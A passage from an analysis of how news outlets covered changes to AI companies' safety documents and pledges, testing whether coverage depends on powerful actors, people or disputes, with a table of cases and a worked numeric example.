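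News outlets can neglect harms too. The Balkan deepfake health advertisements deceived or endangered ordinary people, but entered the AI Incident Database two years late. The victims lived far from the English-speaking outlets that cover AI most closely. As in the disaster studies, the attention a harm receives depends partly on where its victims live.

### The prediction against the cases

The prediction depends heavily on what "powerful actor" means. If the developer qualifies, every case here fits, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all powerful, and no result could count against the theory. A stricter test requires at least one of three things from outside the document: a publicly involved individual, an open dispute, or intervention by a powerful institution. It must also predate the first report, because otherwise the reporter may have added it.

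| Change or evaluation | Outside help before the first report | Early coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons pledge | None known | Bloomberg, the Washington Post, AFP |
| Missing Gemini model card | None known | Transformer, then Fortune |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | None known | TechCrunch, then Fortune |
| Anthropic's ASL-4 promise | None known | Obsolete |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Kaplan's interview, and a Pentagon dispute that week | TIME, CNN and many others |
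| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public dispute known | The Wall Street Journal, the New York Times |
| Model Spec | None known | Reuters and the technology press |
| Anthropic's version 3.3 | None known | Tech Jack Solutions |

Only the pause pledge clearly had help beforehand, and even there the interview was part of the company's release of the news. Five of the other seven events still reached a news agency or a national or business publication. So document changes and evaluations can become news without a person, a conflict or an outside power. One good example is enough to show this, even a hand-picked one.

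The complementarity hypothesis fits these cases better, but partly because it is so flexible. Google's deletion had no central person, but its clear meaning and its connection to weapons made up for that. OpenAI's framework was long and technical, but reporters found a sentence that looked like a retreat. The Model Spec is the hardest case to explain. Scored as before, it would meet about three of the twelve factors, because it was a dated announcement by an American company whose products many readers use, yet Reuters covered it. A defender of the hypothesis could say that OpenAI's fame made up for the missing factors, but Rosengren's objection to such explanations applies here, since fame could then explain coverage of any revision the company announced.

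People and conflicts seem more useful for reviving a story. Lawmakers renewed coverage of the missing Gemini report, as famous signers did for Anthropic's pledge and the researchers' letter did for their dismissal. By then the original events were no longer new, so someone had to act before reporters could write about them again. Axios's July article shows that a reporter can also return to old changes by presenting several together as a trend.

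None of this refutes the weaker prediction that coverage of a document change becomes more likely when a person or dispute draws attention to it. Suppose companies make 400 document changes in a year, and a person or dispute draws attention to 10 of them. Reporters cover 8 of those 10 and 12 of the other 390. Most of the reported changes, 12 out of 20, were then covered without that attention, even though it raised the chance of coverage from about 3% to 80%.
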